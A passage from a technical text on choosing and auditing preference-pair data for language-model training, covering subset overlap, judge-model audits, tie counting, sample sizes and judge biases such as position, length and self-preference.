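Zhang and colleagues also compared the pairs that LossDiff-IRM selects for different target models. The selections for two Pythia models overlapped more than the selections for models from different families, such as Pythia and Llama. Differences in the share of data selected don't explain this. The rule kept 52 to 64 per cent of the data for the Pythia models and 64 per cent for Llama and Qwen, so the overlap expected by chance is never higher within the Pythia family than between families.

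The training settings could explain some of the difference between model families, since the scores depend on a short training run. Zhang and colleagues trained all the parameters of the Pythia models with a very low learning rate. For Llama and Qwen, they trained only a small set of added parameters, at a learning rate 400 times higher.

If a metric's scores depend on a training run, the run and the selection should also be repeated with another random seed. The overlap between the two resulting subsets is the highest one can reasonably expect in other comparisons. If it is 0.80, an overlap of 0.75 between the subsets selected for two target models leaves little difference to explain.

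### Length, topic, source and difficulty

Two metrics can overlap more than chance predicts for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length. If each selects 24,000 pairs from the longer half of the 60,000 pairs, and their selections are otherwise unrelated, they overlap by 0.80, twice the chance level.

Profiling each subset reveals such preferences. One can compare the average number of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and the difference between them, since training on pairs with longer chosen responses can teach a model to write more. One can also compare the share of prompts on each topic, such as code, mathematics or advice. The source model matters in datasets like UltraFeedback, where 17 models wrote the responses, because a metric that mostly pairs the strongest models with the weakest may be selecting pairs by which models wrote them. A simple measure of prompt difficulty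 is the average score of all the responses to a prompt, or the target model's own success rate where answers can be checked. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) analyses five widely used preference datasets. Annotated versions of four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, are public, which saves some of this labelling.

The random subset is the baseline. With 24,000 pairs, almost every difference from it will be statistically significant, so only the size of a difference matters. If a metric favours long responses, a second random subset with the same length distribution as the metric's subset helps to separate length from whatever else the metric measures.

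The clearest published comparison predates most work on preference data. In *Comprehensive Bench-marking of Entropy and Margin Based Scoring Metrics for Data Selection*, Sabbineni, Anand and Minakova (2023) chose extra training examples for a Portuguese-language voice assistant. One metric was the entropy of the model's prediction about a request's domain, such as music or weather. The other, EL2N, was the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. They built five sets of equal size, one of them chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of examples that any two sets have in common.

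| | Entropy | Entropy with limits | EL2N, mostly easy | EL2N, mostly hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Entropy | | 89.9 | 7.1 | 33.6 |
| Entropy with limits | | | 6.7 | 36.6 |
| EL2N, mostly easy | | | | 19.7 |

The random row shows that chance alone gives an overlap of between 7 and 8 per cent. The entropy set shares 33.6 per cent with the mostly hard EL2N set, more than four times that level, but its overlap with the mostly easy EL2N set is no higher than chance. The two EL2N sets use the same score, yet they overlap less with each other than the mostly hard one does with the entropy set.

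Entropy also selected fewer home-automation requests than random sampling did, because people phrase these similarly and the model is rarely unsure about them. About 4,000 of the examples entropy selected for one domain were repetitions of two requests. Sabbineni and colleagues therefore capped repetitions at 20 and set a minimum share for each domain, which produced the "with limits" set. Preference datasets can also contain repeated prompts, which a count of shared pairs won't reveal.

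### The pairs that only one metric selects

Two metrics divide a dataset into four groups. In the example with 60,000 pairs, both metrics select 12,000, each selects another 12,000 that the other leaves out, and 24,000 remain unselected. Any difference in average quality between the two subsets comes from the pairs that only one metric selects, because the shared pairs contribute equally to both. For subsets of equal size and any property $q$ of a single pair,

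$$\bar q_A - \bar q_B = (1 - O)\,\big(\bar q_{A\text{ only}} - \bar q_{B\text{ only}}\big).$$

Suppose that subsets $A$ and $B$ share half their pairs, and that the labels are correct for 85 per cent of the shared pairs, 80 per cent of the pairs only in $A$, and 70 per cent of the pairs only in $B$. Subset $A$ then has 82.5 per cent correct labels and subset $B$ has 77.5 per cent. The difference between the subsets is 5 points, although the difference between the pairs they don't share is 10. If the subsets shared 90 per cent of their pairs, the difference between them would be only 1 point.

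Dilution increases the number of pairs an audit has to check. For the difference between the two groups of unshared pairs to be twice its standard error, an audit needs about 150 pairs from each group. Detecting the diluted difference by sampling from the whole subsets takes about 500 from each. This number grows roughly with $1/(1-O)^2$, where $O$ is the overlap, so at an overlap of 0.9 it is about 100 times the number needed when sampling only unshared pairs. An audit of the labels by people or a judge model should therefore draw most of its sample from the unshared pairs.

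The formula applies to averages over pairs, such as mean length or the share of correct labels. It does not apply to the win rate after training, because the effect of one pair depends on which other pairs the model was trained on.

### Overlap and training results

If $q$ is the gradient of a pair's loss and no gradient is larger than $G$, then by the same formula the average gradients of the two subsets differ by at most $2(1-O)G$. Nearly identical subsets therefore push the model in nearly the same direction, at least at the start of training. When the overlap is low, this bound is too loose to be useful.

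*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows both cases. It compares rules for building preference pairs from a pool of candidate answers. Each answer is scored on two conditions it has to meet, and the rules differ in how they combine the two scores. The reference rule, called a gate, considers the second score only for answers that pass the first condition. In a small reranking model trained with ten random seeds per rule, the gate reached a success rate of 51.2 per cent. A rule that shared 94 per cent of its pairs with the gate reached 50.9 per cent, and one that shared only 26 per cent still reached 50.6. The success rate fell clearly only below an overlap of 0.2, to 46.0 per cent at the lowest.

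Full training runs gave less orderly results. In one task, where an answer had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement, the gate led to a success rate of 75.8 per cent.

| Overlap with the gate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59.6 |
| 0.14 | 67.5 |
| 0.15 | 77.0 |
| 0.21 | 57.1 |
| 0.26 | 51.9 |

The rule that performed as well as the gate shared only 15 per cent of its pairs, and the rule with the most pairs in common performed worst. Across tasks, the three rules with an overlap of at least 0.79 all scored within 0.7 points of the gate, as the guarantee would suggest. In two of those three cases, the gate had not improved on a simpler baseline, so those two cases are weak evidence.

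Sabbineni and colleagues found a similar pattern. Compared with random selection, the entropy set reduced their main error measure by 2.4 per cent and the mostly easy EL2N set reduced it by 2.1 per cent, although the two sets overlapped only as much as expected by chance. The mostly hard EL2N set shared a third of its examples with the entropy set but brought almost no improvement.

Low overlap between two subsets of preference pairs is little help in judging which subset is better, as the explicit and implicit margins show. Deng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the 2,000 pairs with the largest explicit margins and, separately, on the 2,000 with the largest implicit margins. On UltraFeedback, the win rates were 91 and 90 per cent respectively. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, they were 66 per cent for the explicit margin and 31 per cent for the implicit margin,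 compared with 47 per cent for random pairs.

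## Checking the selected pairs with a stronger judge

Counting the pairs that two metrics both select shows where the metrics disagree, but not which one selects more correctly labelled pairs. That requires comparing the responses again. People need a long time to read hundreds of pairs per metric, so researchers usually use a stronger judge, a language model more capable than whatever produced the labels. The judge reads each prompt with its two responses and picks the better one. The agreement rate is the share of checked pairs on which the judge picks the response labelled as chosen.

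### The GPT-4 check of the alignment potential

Huang and colleagues ran such an audit to defend the use of absolute values in $M_{AP}$, which are meant to rank mislabelled pairs like the *Zulu Dawn* one lower than $M_+$ does. If the absolute values work, the pairs at the top of the $M_{AP}$ ranking should have fewer wrong labels than those at the top of the $M_+$ ranking.

The researchers ranked the Gemma variant of UltraFeedback by each metric and took the top 10 per cent, about 6,000 pairs. To limit the cost, they sampled 1,000 pairs from the selected subsets for the judge, GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. Using the judging instructions of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4 read each prompt with both responses and chose one. The researchers counted how often its choice matched ArmoRM's label, then repeated the test with the Llama variant. On both datasets,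 GPT-4's choices matched the labels more often for pairs selected using $M_{AP}$ than for pairs selected using the other metrics.

The two metrics differ only in how they score pairs with a negative implicit margin $m$, so the audit supports only the claim that a strongly negative margin from the target model suggests the label may be wrong.

The GPT-4 check doesn't establish that $M_{AP}$ finds better labels than random selection would. Huang and colleagues report no agreement rate for a random subset or for subsets chosen by either simple margin. In a hypothetical example, GPT-4 agrees with 60 per cent of the labels that the target model strongly contradicts and with 80 per cent of the others. If strongly contradicted pairs make up half of the $M_+$ subset, its agreement rate is 70 per cent. A random sample of the other pairs would reach about 80 per cent.

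The invented figures also show why the comparison can't settle whether strong contradictions come from bad labels more often than from bad models, which is the assumption behind the absolute values. That would require agreement below 50 per cent on the contradicted pairs, not just lower agreement than on other pairs. At 60 per cent, most of the contradicted labels would be right (if GPT-4 is), and $M_{AP}$ would discard more pairs where the target model is wrong than pairs where the reward model is wrong. The target model's mistakes may be what it most needs to learn from. A direct test would audit the pairs with a strongly negative $m$ separately.

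The $M_{AP}$ pairs also probably have larger explicit margins. A very negative $m$ alone can give a pair a high $M_+$ score, but not a high $M_{AP}$ score. Judges tend to agree with labels more often when the explicit margin is large, so some of the advantage of $M_{AP}$ may come from the larger margins.

The audit is also hard to connect with the training experiments, which used the top 40 per cent of the data and did not include $M_+$. Only $M_{AP}$ appears in both, so these results do not show whether the metric with the higher agreement rate also leads to the better model. GPT-4 Turbo judges both the audit and the two benchmarks, so any bias it has could favour the same metric in all three.

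Huang and colleagues concede that GPT-4 can be wrong, but argue that a pair is less likely to be mislabelled when GPT-4 agrees with its label. This is a reasonable basis for comparing two subsets, as long as GPT-4 errs about equally often on both.

### Running the audit

A more informative audit would sample both the pairs each metric selects and the pairs it leaves out. It would also include a random sample of the whole dataset as a common baseline for all the metrics. Where the selected subsets overlap heavily, most of the sample should come from pairs they do not share.

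The three agreement rates should also be consistent with one another. If a metric selects 40 per cent of the data, and the judge agrees with 85 per cent of the selected labels and 78 per cent of the rest, its agreement on the random sample should be near 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 78 = 80.8 per cent. A figure far from this suggests a mistake in the sampling.

The judge's prompt must not reveal which response is marked as chosen, the reward model's scores, which model wrote each response or which metric selected the pair. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judges of serial drama scripts, blinded its five human raters by hiding where each script came from and randomising the order of the two versions. Besides a preference, each rater gave a confidence level, one main reason and a quoted line as evidence. A judge model can give the same details, which later help to show whether it favoured correct responses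 or merely longer ones.

*DramaGrow* also recorded its 135 test pairs in a signed file before anyone saw the labels for its main test, which rules out redrawing the sample to get a better result. In an audit of preference pairs, it makes sense to fix the judge's version and prompt in advance too, since changing either after seeing the results has the same effect as redrawing the sample.

Many judges favour the response in a particular position, so the order of the responses can change how often a judge agrees with the labels. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 20 per cent of pairs. On the other 80 per cent, its preference doesn't depend on the order and matches the label nine times in ten, which gives agreement on 72 per cent of all pairs. If the chosen response always comes first, the measured agreement rate is 72 + 20 = 92 per cent. If the order is random, it is 72 + 10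 = 82 per cent. The judge must see every pair in both orders to reveal that it has no stable preference on a fifth of them.

The usual approach is to merge the verdicts from the two response orders into one. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which examines how people informally test language models, resolved each pair of swapped comparisons to a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie before computing agreement between judges. A simple rule for audits is to count a preference only if the judge picks the same response both times, and otherwise record a tie. Huang and colleagues mention neither swapped orders nor ties. If GPT-4 had no stable preference on many of their pairs, their rates would depend partly on whether the chosen response was shown first or second.

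Some audits report Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa instead of the raw agreement rate, but kappa can mislead when one answer dominates. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of whether judges respond to the property they are meant to measure, human annotators had raw agreement of 97.6 per cent on one type of pair. Fleiss's kappa was only 0.324 because the answer was almost always "same". A threshold on kappa would have discarded the cleanest group of pairs in that part of the study.

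In an audit of preference labels, the problem can be more extreme. If the two possible verdicts are "chosen" and "rejected", the dataset's own verdict is "chosen" on every pair. Expected agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is zero however good the labels are. If the verdicts are "first" and "second" instead, and the order is random, chance agreement is 50 per cent. Without ties, an agreement rate $a$ then gives

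$$\kappa = \frac{a - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2a - 1.$$

If the order of the two responses in each pair was random, the raw agreement rate is enough. Converting a rate of 85 per cent to a kappa of 0.70 adds no information.

### Counting ties

A judge that must choose between two nearly identical responses will guess, which pulls the agreement rate towards 50 per cent. Allowing ties avoids this, but the agreement rate then depends on how one counts them. The invented figures below are for two subsets with 1,000 audited pairs each.

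| | Subset A | Subset B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the chosen response | 700 | 800 |
| Tie | 200 | 20 |
| Judge prefers the rejected response | 100 | 180 |
| Agreement over all pairs | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Agreement with ties as half | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Agreement without ties | 87.5% | 81.6% |

Subset B has the higher agreement rate over all pairs, but it also has nearly twice as many labels that the judge would reverse. The better subset depends on whether reversed labels do more harm than pairs in which neither response is better. Readers can work this out only if the audit reports all three counts. Adding a "both bad" option would identify pairs like the burglary example.

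*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes preference pairs built from a judge's ratings of legal answers. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from other judges' ratings, 91.7 per cent kept their direction and 1.2 per cent reversed. The remaining 7 per cent or so presumably no longer had a clear winner. Counting these as errors along with the reversals would give an error rate of 8.3 per cent, about seven times the share of pairs that reversed.

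Judges also differ in how often they declare a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising inside chatbot answers, compares eight judges and reports large differences in tie rates, which affected both raw and chance-corrected agreement. The question format also matters. For *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had 25 models score the two conversations in each pair separately, and counted equal scores as ties. Tie rates ranged from 3.4 to 56.9 per cent, and models that used fewer distinct scores tended to be less accurate. An audit should therefore show the judge both responses together, and use the same judge and prompt for every subset.

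### How many pairs to audit

With $n$ audited pairs, an agreement rate $p$ has a 95 per cent interval of roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

To compare two subsets, one needs an interval for the difference between their rates. If the samples are independent, this is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

Suppose the judge agrees with 85 per cent of the labels in one subset and 78 per cent in another (again, invented figures). With 1,000 pairs from each, the difference is 7 ± 3.4 points, so the first subset very probably has the higher agreement rate. With 50 pairs from each, the difference is 7 ± 15 points, so the second subset could easily have the higher rate.

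With about 235 pairs from each subset, the confidence interval around an observed difference of 7 points would only just exclude zero. But the observed difference varies from sample to sample, so if the true difference is 7 points, an audit of that size will miss it about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 480 pairs from each subset. Since every pair needs two verdicts, one for each order of the responses, comparing two subsets requires about 1,900 calls to the judge.

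Showing 1,000 pairs in both orders reduces the effect of position, but the sample size is still 1,000 because the two verdicts on a pair don't count as two observations. These intervals also cover only the error from auditing a sample instead of the whole subset. If the judge is wrong about 10 per cent of all pairs, a larger sample won't reduce that error rate.

### Why obvious pairs score well

The most serious difficulty is that a metric can reach a high agreement rate just by selecting pairs that are easy to judge. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response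 higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

Two examples show what the average margin measures. In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, while the rejected one supplies an address and warns that it may be out of date, and the average margin is 9.16. In the other pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask what kind the user has in mind. The average margin is 0.0027, and reversing the label would make little difference.

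Wang and colleagues sorted a separate validation set by average margin, divided it into groups of 500 pairs and had GPT-4 relabel them.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4's agreement with the original label |
|---|---|
| Largest positive margins | 95.6% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Most negative margins | 16.4% |

Any metric that favours large explicit margins will therefore do well in an audit, whether or not its pairs are useful for training. The Tabasco pair, which the target model already orders correctly, would probably pass. A metric that selects pairs on which the model is undecided is at a disadvantage, because many of those pairs are hard for the judge too.

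Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The two groups with the lowest margins produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and the next two produced models that were about 50 per cent accurate. The other six all produced good models, but the group with the largest margins did not produce the best one. On those pairs the training loss fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, which the researchers attributed to the model learning superficial patterns.

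These results come from reward models, and a language model trained by preference optimisation might respond differently. The agreement rate was a good predictor of which tenths were harmful but a poor predictor of which of the sound tenths was most useful. An audit is likewise best used to reject subsets with many wrong labels, not to rank the subsets that pass.

A result from Yeh and Li supports the same point for preference optimisation. One cleaning method in their benchmark uses GPT-4o to score both responses and removes the pair if the rejected response scores higher. If GPT-4o then audited the remaining pairs, it would disagree with almost none of the labels. But when they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on HelpSteer2, this cleaning lowered the average reward of the model's responses from 6.51 to 5.66. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it raised the average from 6.32 to 6.93, and on the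 other two datasets the gains were small.

The loss on HelpSteer2 may be partly due to the dataset's small size, which cleaning reduced further. However, removing the pairs that most of a committee of six reward models rejected raised the average reward on HelpSteer2 to 6.83. This method also produced a higher average reward than the GPT-4o filter on the other three datasets. Near-perfect agreement with one judge therefore did not guarantee better training, and it was not the best target among the methods tested.

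### Comparing pairs at matched margins

Comparing the metrics on pairs of similar difficulty can separate the effect of correct labels from that of easy pairs. The simplest way is to group the audited pairs by explicit margin and compare agreement within each group. In the invented example below, metric A tends to select pairs with large margins and metric B those with small ones.

| Explicit margin | Share of A's pairs | Agreement in A | Share of B's pairs | Agreement in B | Share of the dataset |
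|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 80% | 30% | 84% | 40% |
| Large | 60% | 95% | 20% | 96% | 20% |
| All pairs | | 87% | | 77% | |

Overall, A is 10 points ahead. Yet B has the higher agreement rate in every group, and it trails only because half of its pairs are hard. For a single comparison, one can weight the groups by their share of the whole dataset:

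$$A: \; 0.4 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 95 = 75.0,$$
$$B: \; 0.4 \times 65 + 0.4 \times 84 + 0.2 \times 96 = 78.8.$$

At matched margins, metric B's agreement rate is 3.8 points higher. This is an estimate of the difference if both metrics selected easy and hard pairs in the same proportions as the dataset.

Matching makes the estimate less precise if pairs are sampled at random. Of 1,000 pairs from A, only about 100 have small margins, but they count for 40 per cent of the weighted result. The interval for the difference between A and B is then about ±4.9 points. Auditing equal numbers from each margin group narrows it to ±3.8 points, which only just distinguishes B's lead from zero.

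The margins used for matching should come from a reward model that was not used for the labels or for either metric. Otherwise the group of large margins mixes easy pairs with ones like the *Zulu Dawn* pair, where the labelling model scored the chosen response too highly. A separate model also helps when one of the metrics is the explicit margin. The top 10 per cent by that metric contains no pairs with small margins, so the metrics can't be compared in the lower groups. Some of the same pairs will have small margins when another model scores them.

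Instead of using groups, one can match each audited pair from the selected subset with an unselected pair that has nearly the same explicit margin, then compare the judge's agreement with the labels on the two sets. If agreement is still higher on the selected pairs, the metric provides information about the labels that the margin alone does not. One can also match on response length and topic, though each added property makes close matches harder to find.

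### Kept and discarded pairs against human labels

Two studies from 2026 tested judge-based filters by asking people about both the kept and the discarded pairs. Neither used the metrics described so far, but both show what we can infer about a label when a judge approves it.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, built preference pairs to train an automatic evaluator of grammar correction. Each pair contains two corrected versions of the same sentence. Three judge models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3, chose the better version, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones, on which the models had split two to one. For each pair, they chose the better version or marked the pair as too difficult to decide. The researchers counted it as a human consensus if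 at least three of the four people chose the same version.

The consensus, where there was one, matched the judges' preference on 77.4 per cent of the kept pairs (24 of 31) and 57.9 per cent of the discarded pairs (11 of 19). The counts for all 100 pairs, including those without a consensus, give a different impression.

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| People confirm the judges' preference | 24 | 11 |
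| People prefer the other version | 7 | 8 |
| No human consensus | 19 | 31 |

People contradicted the judges almost equally often in the two groups. The main difference was in the number of pairs without a clear human preference, and this result is also better supported. Ryu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027 for the difference in consensus, whereas the difference between 77.4 and 57.9 per cent has an interval of about 27 points either way. So in this sample the filter worked mostly by removing ambiguous pairs. That may well be useful when training an evaluator, but the same effect lets a metric score well by choosing obvious pairs.

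On an existing set of grammar corrections with human preferences, the three judges were individually right on 76 to 81 per cent of pairs, and their majority vote was right on 79 per cent. When all three agreed, they were right on 83 per cent. Obvious pairs probably explain part of this higher figure too, because it leaves out every pair that divided the judges, and those are likely to be the hard ones. It therefore doesn't show that three judges are more accurate than one on the same pairs.

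Chang and colleagues measured difficulty separately. They generated pairs of customer-service conversations in which the same agent handled the same task twice, each time with instructions to do well, passably or badly on one criterion, such as friendliness. They labelled the conversation whose instructions asked for the better performance as the better one. This label is wrong if the instructions had no effect or the opposite effect. Two judge models then compared the conversations in turn, without seeing the instructions, and either judge could reject the pair if it disagreed with the label.

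Six people, in two panels of three, assessed 150 unfiltered pairs. The panel majorities confirmed 73.3 per cent of the labels overall and 84.6 per cent of those on the 104 pairs that both judges accepted.

| | Pairs | Labels confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the first judge | 36 | 14 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by the second judge | 10 | 8 | 80.0% |
| Accepted by both | 104 | 88 | 84.6% |

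The published intervals for the unfiltered and filtered sets, 66 to 80 and 76 to 90 per cent, overlap slightly. The overlap makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because the filtered pairs are part of the unfiltered set. People confirmed 47.8 per cent of the 46 discarded pairs, which is 37 ± 16 percentage points lower than the rate for the kept pairs. Together the judges removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels, but also 22 of the 110 right ones.

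Nearly all of the benefit came from the first judge. The second judge rejected ten pairs, of which eight (80 per cent, interval about 49 to 94) were correctly labelled, but ten pairs are too few to conclude that it was useless. Both judges had also generated some of the conversations, so neither was stronger than the models that produced the data. The gain therefore came from a blind second comparison rather than from greater ability, and how much a stronger judge would add remains unknown.

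The panel also rated its confidence in each verdict from 0 to 2. Average confidence was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after, and it was the same for pairs the first judge rejected as for those it accepted. This suggests that the filter did not simply keep the pairs that people found easy, although a sample of this size could miss differences smaller than about 0.2.

The filter did favour large differences in another sense. When one conversation had instructions to do well and the other to do badly, 72 per cent of attempts passed both judges, compared with 57 and 53 per cent for the two narrower contrasts. Chang and colleagues restored much of the balance by generating new conversations for rejected cases, up to twice. The final dataset of 1,000 pairs has 359 with the widest contrast and 328 and 313 with the narrower ones. Someone selecting from a fixed dataset can't replace rejected pairs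 this way, so a similar filter would leave a larger share of easy pairs.

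## How judges err and how to allow for it

If a judge agrees with 85 per cent of the labels, the other 15 per cent may be wrong, or all the labels may be right and the judge wrong where it disagrees. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the judge errs, and on which pairs.

### Agreement with people since 2023

Much of the early confidence in judge models came from one experiment. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 per cent of non-tied votes, while people agreed with each other on 81 per cent. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent, where chance agreement would be 33 per cent. GPT-4's agreement with people on non-tied votes rose from 70 per cent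 to nearly 100 per cent as the gap between the win rates of the two models being compared widened, so the 85 per cent figure depends on how many easy comparisons the sample contains.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including the leading models of early 2026. Human preferences again came from MT-Bench, and JudgeBench supplied labels marking which answer is objectively correct. The table shows the percentage of labels that each of several judges matched, excluding comparisons that people judged to be ties.

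| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2 | 66.7 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1 | 66.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6 | 81.2 | 94.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9 | 96.4 | 95.6 |

Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models may do better in normal use. Even so, the best judges make few errors on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, none of the 21 judges scored above 85.1 per cent, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023.

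Disagreement between people probably explains why. Suppose each person sides with the majority view of a pair with probability $m$. Two people then agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, so agreement of 81 per cent implies $m = 0.89$. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual's vote 89 per cent of the time, which is the maximum possible. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum can be as low as 81 per cent. Today's judges are somewhere near the maximum, so MT-Bench is of little use for telling which of them is more capable.

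Norman and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, and attribute the gap between kappa and the raw agreement percentages to chance agreement. But with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The lower values probably reflect ties, which the percentages leave out. A kappa of 0.5 corresponds to about 67 per cent agreement, close to what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

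### Position

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50 per cent and the share of verdicts that favoured the first response. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. This measure can miss bias in a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others. The share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped detects both kinds of bias. The median share was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on the harder JudgeBench.

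The direction of position bias also varies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, the first position was favoured on every criterion. On a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, and in 87 per cent of them it chose the second position in both orders.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in four older open-weight models, which changed their winner on 55.4 per cent of pairs after the two responses swapped places. Random guessing can't produce this rate, because a judge that picks a given response with probability $q$ whatever the order contradicts itself with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is never more than one half.

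Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable.

Position bias most affects subsets with many close pairs. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 10 per cent of the pairs in subset A and 30 per cent of those in subset B, and agrees with 90 per cent of the labels on the other pairs in both. With random order, the agreement rates are 86 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B. If the chosen response always comes first, they are 91 and 93 per cent, so B scores higher. Both gaps arise because the judge picks the first response more often in B, so neither is evidence of a difference in label quality.

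### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated the effect of length by giving five judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter version.

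Formatting mattered more. When judge models compared the same content in markdown, with headings and lists for example, and in plain prose, the equivalent score ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of these pairs. They chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

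Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about length. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, and they suggest that length is no longer a leading concern with standard prompts. Their judges included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models doesn't explain the conflict. The prompts differed, but the choice of pairs may matter more. Most ordinary pairs differ in quality, and length may decide the verdict only when the two responses are about equally good. *PRIMEAPE* supports this explanation, because when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7 per cent of the time.

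An audit can check for length bias by splitting its pairs according to which response is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines this bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. For example, a judge might agree with 90 per cent of correct labels when the chosen response is longer and 75 per cent when it is shorter. It would then agree with 87 per cent of the labels in a correctly labelled subset where 80 per cent of the chosen responses are longer, and with 82.5 per cent where half are longer. A metric such as preference perplexity, which tends to select pairs with long chosen responses, would therefore score higher in the audit even if the labels it selected were no more accurate.

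### Text from the judge's own family

A judge may often prefer answers from its own model family because those answers are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same answers. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families each assessed answers from all four families to 194 prompts, but no judge assessed its own answers. Answers received 6.7 points more support from the judge of their own family than from the other three judges. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it did not shrink when the analysis accounted for blind human verdicts.

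Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. They assigned such text about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated self-preference by 61 per cent. Familiarity would also explain why hiding model names helps so little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines medical answers, reports that revealing the names reduced self-preference by only about 8 per cent.

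Suppose the judge's family wrote the chosen response in 40 per cent of subset A's pairs and the rejected response in 10 per cent, with the shares reversed in subset B. If other families wrote everything else, a bias of 6.7 points towards the judge's own family raises A's agreement rate by about two points and lowers B's by two. Such an imbalance could easily occur in the original UltraFeedback, but is unlikely in its Llama and Gemma variants, where one model wrote both responses in each pair.

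### Questions the judge cannot answer

GPT-4o was a much less accurate judge on the difficult questions in JudgeBench. Its accuracy was 67 per cent on these questions, which have objectively correct answers, compared with 83 per cent on human preferences. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on the JudgeBench questions.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of this weakness, in which a judge without a reference answer has to solve the question itself and compare its solution with the answer it is judging. Its verdicts should therefore fall to chance when it can only guess. *S2J* (2025) also reports that models with stronger problem-solving skills are better judges. But spotting an error can be easier than avoiding it. In *Cliff* (2026), Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B solved noticeably fewer maths problems than the strongest model tested, yet still reliably located the first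 mistake in other models' solutions.

A judge can also wrongly grade answers to problems it can solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong maths answer in 14 of 20 trials, misled by the answers it was reading. When they had it solve each problem separately and then put that solution in the judging prompt, it failed in 3 of 20.

A metric that tends to select hard technical prompts will therefore produce a subset with an agreement rate closer to 50 per cent, however good the subset's labels are.

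### Correcting for the judge's accuracy

If the judge's accuracy is known, one can estimate the share of correct labels from the agreement rate. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge is right about a pair and $p$ the share of labels that are correct. The judge agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

$$A = ap + (1-a)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{A - (1-a)}{2a - 1}.$$

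With a judge accuracy of 0.85 and an agreement rate of 0.78,

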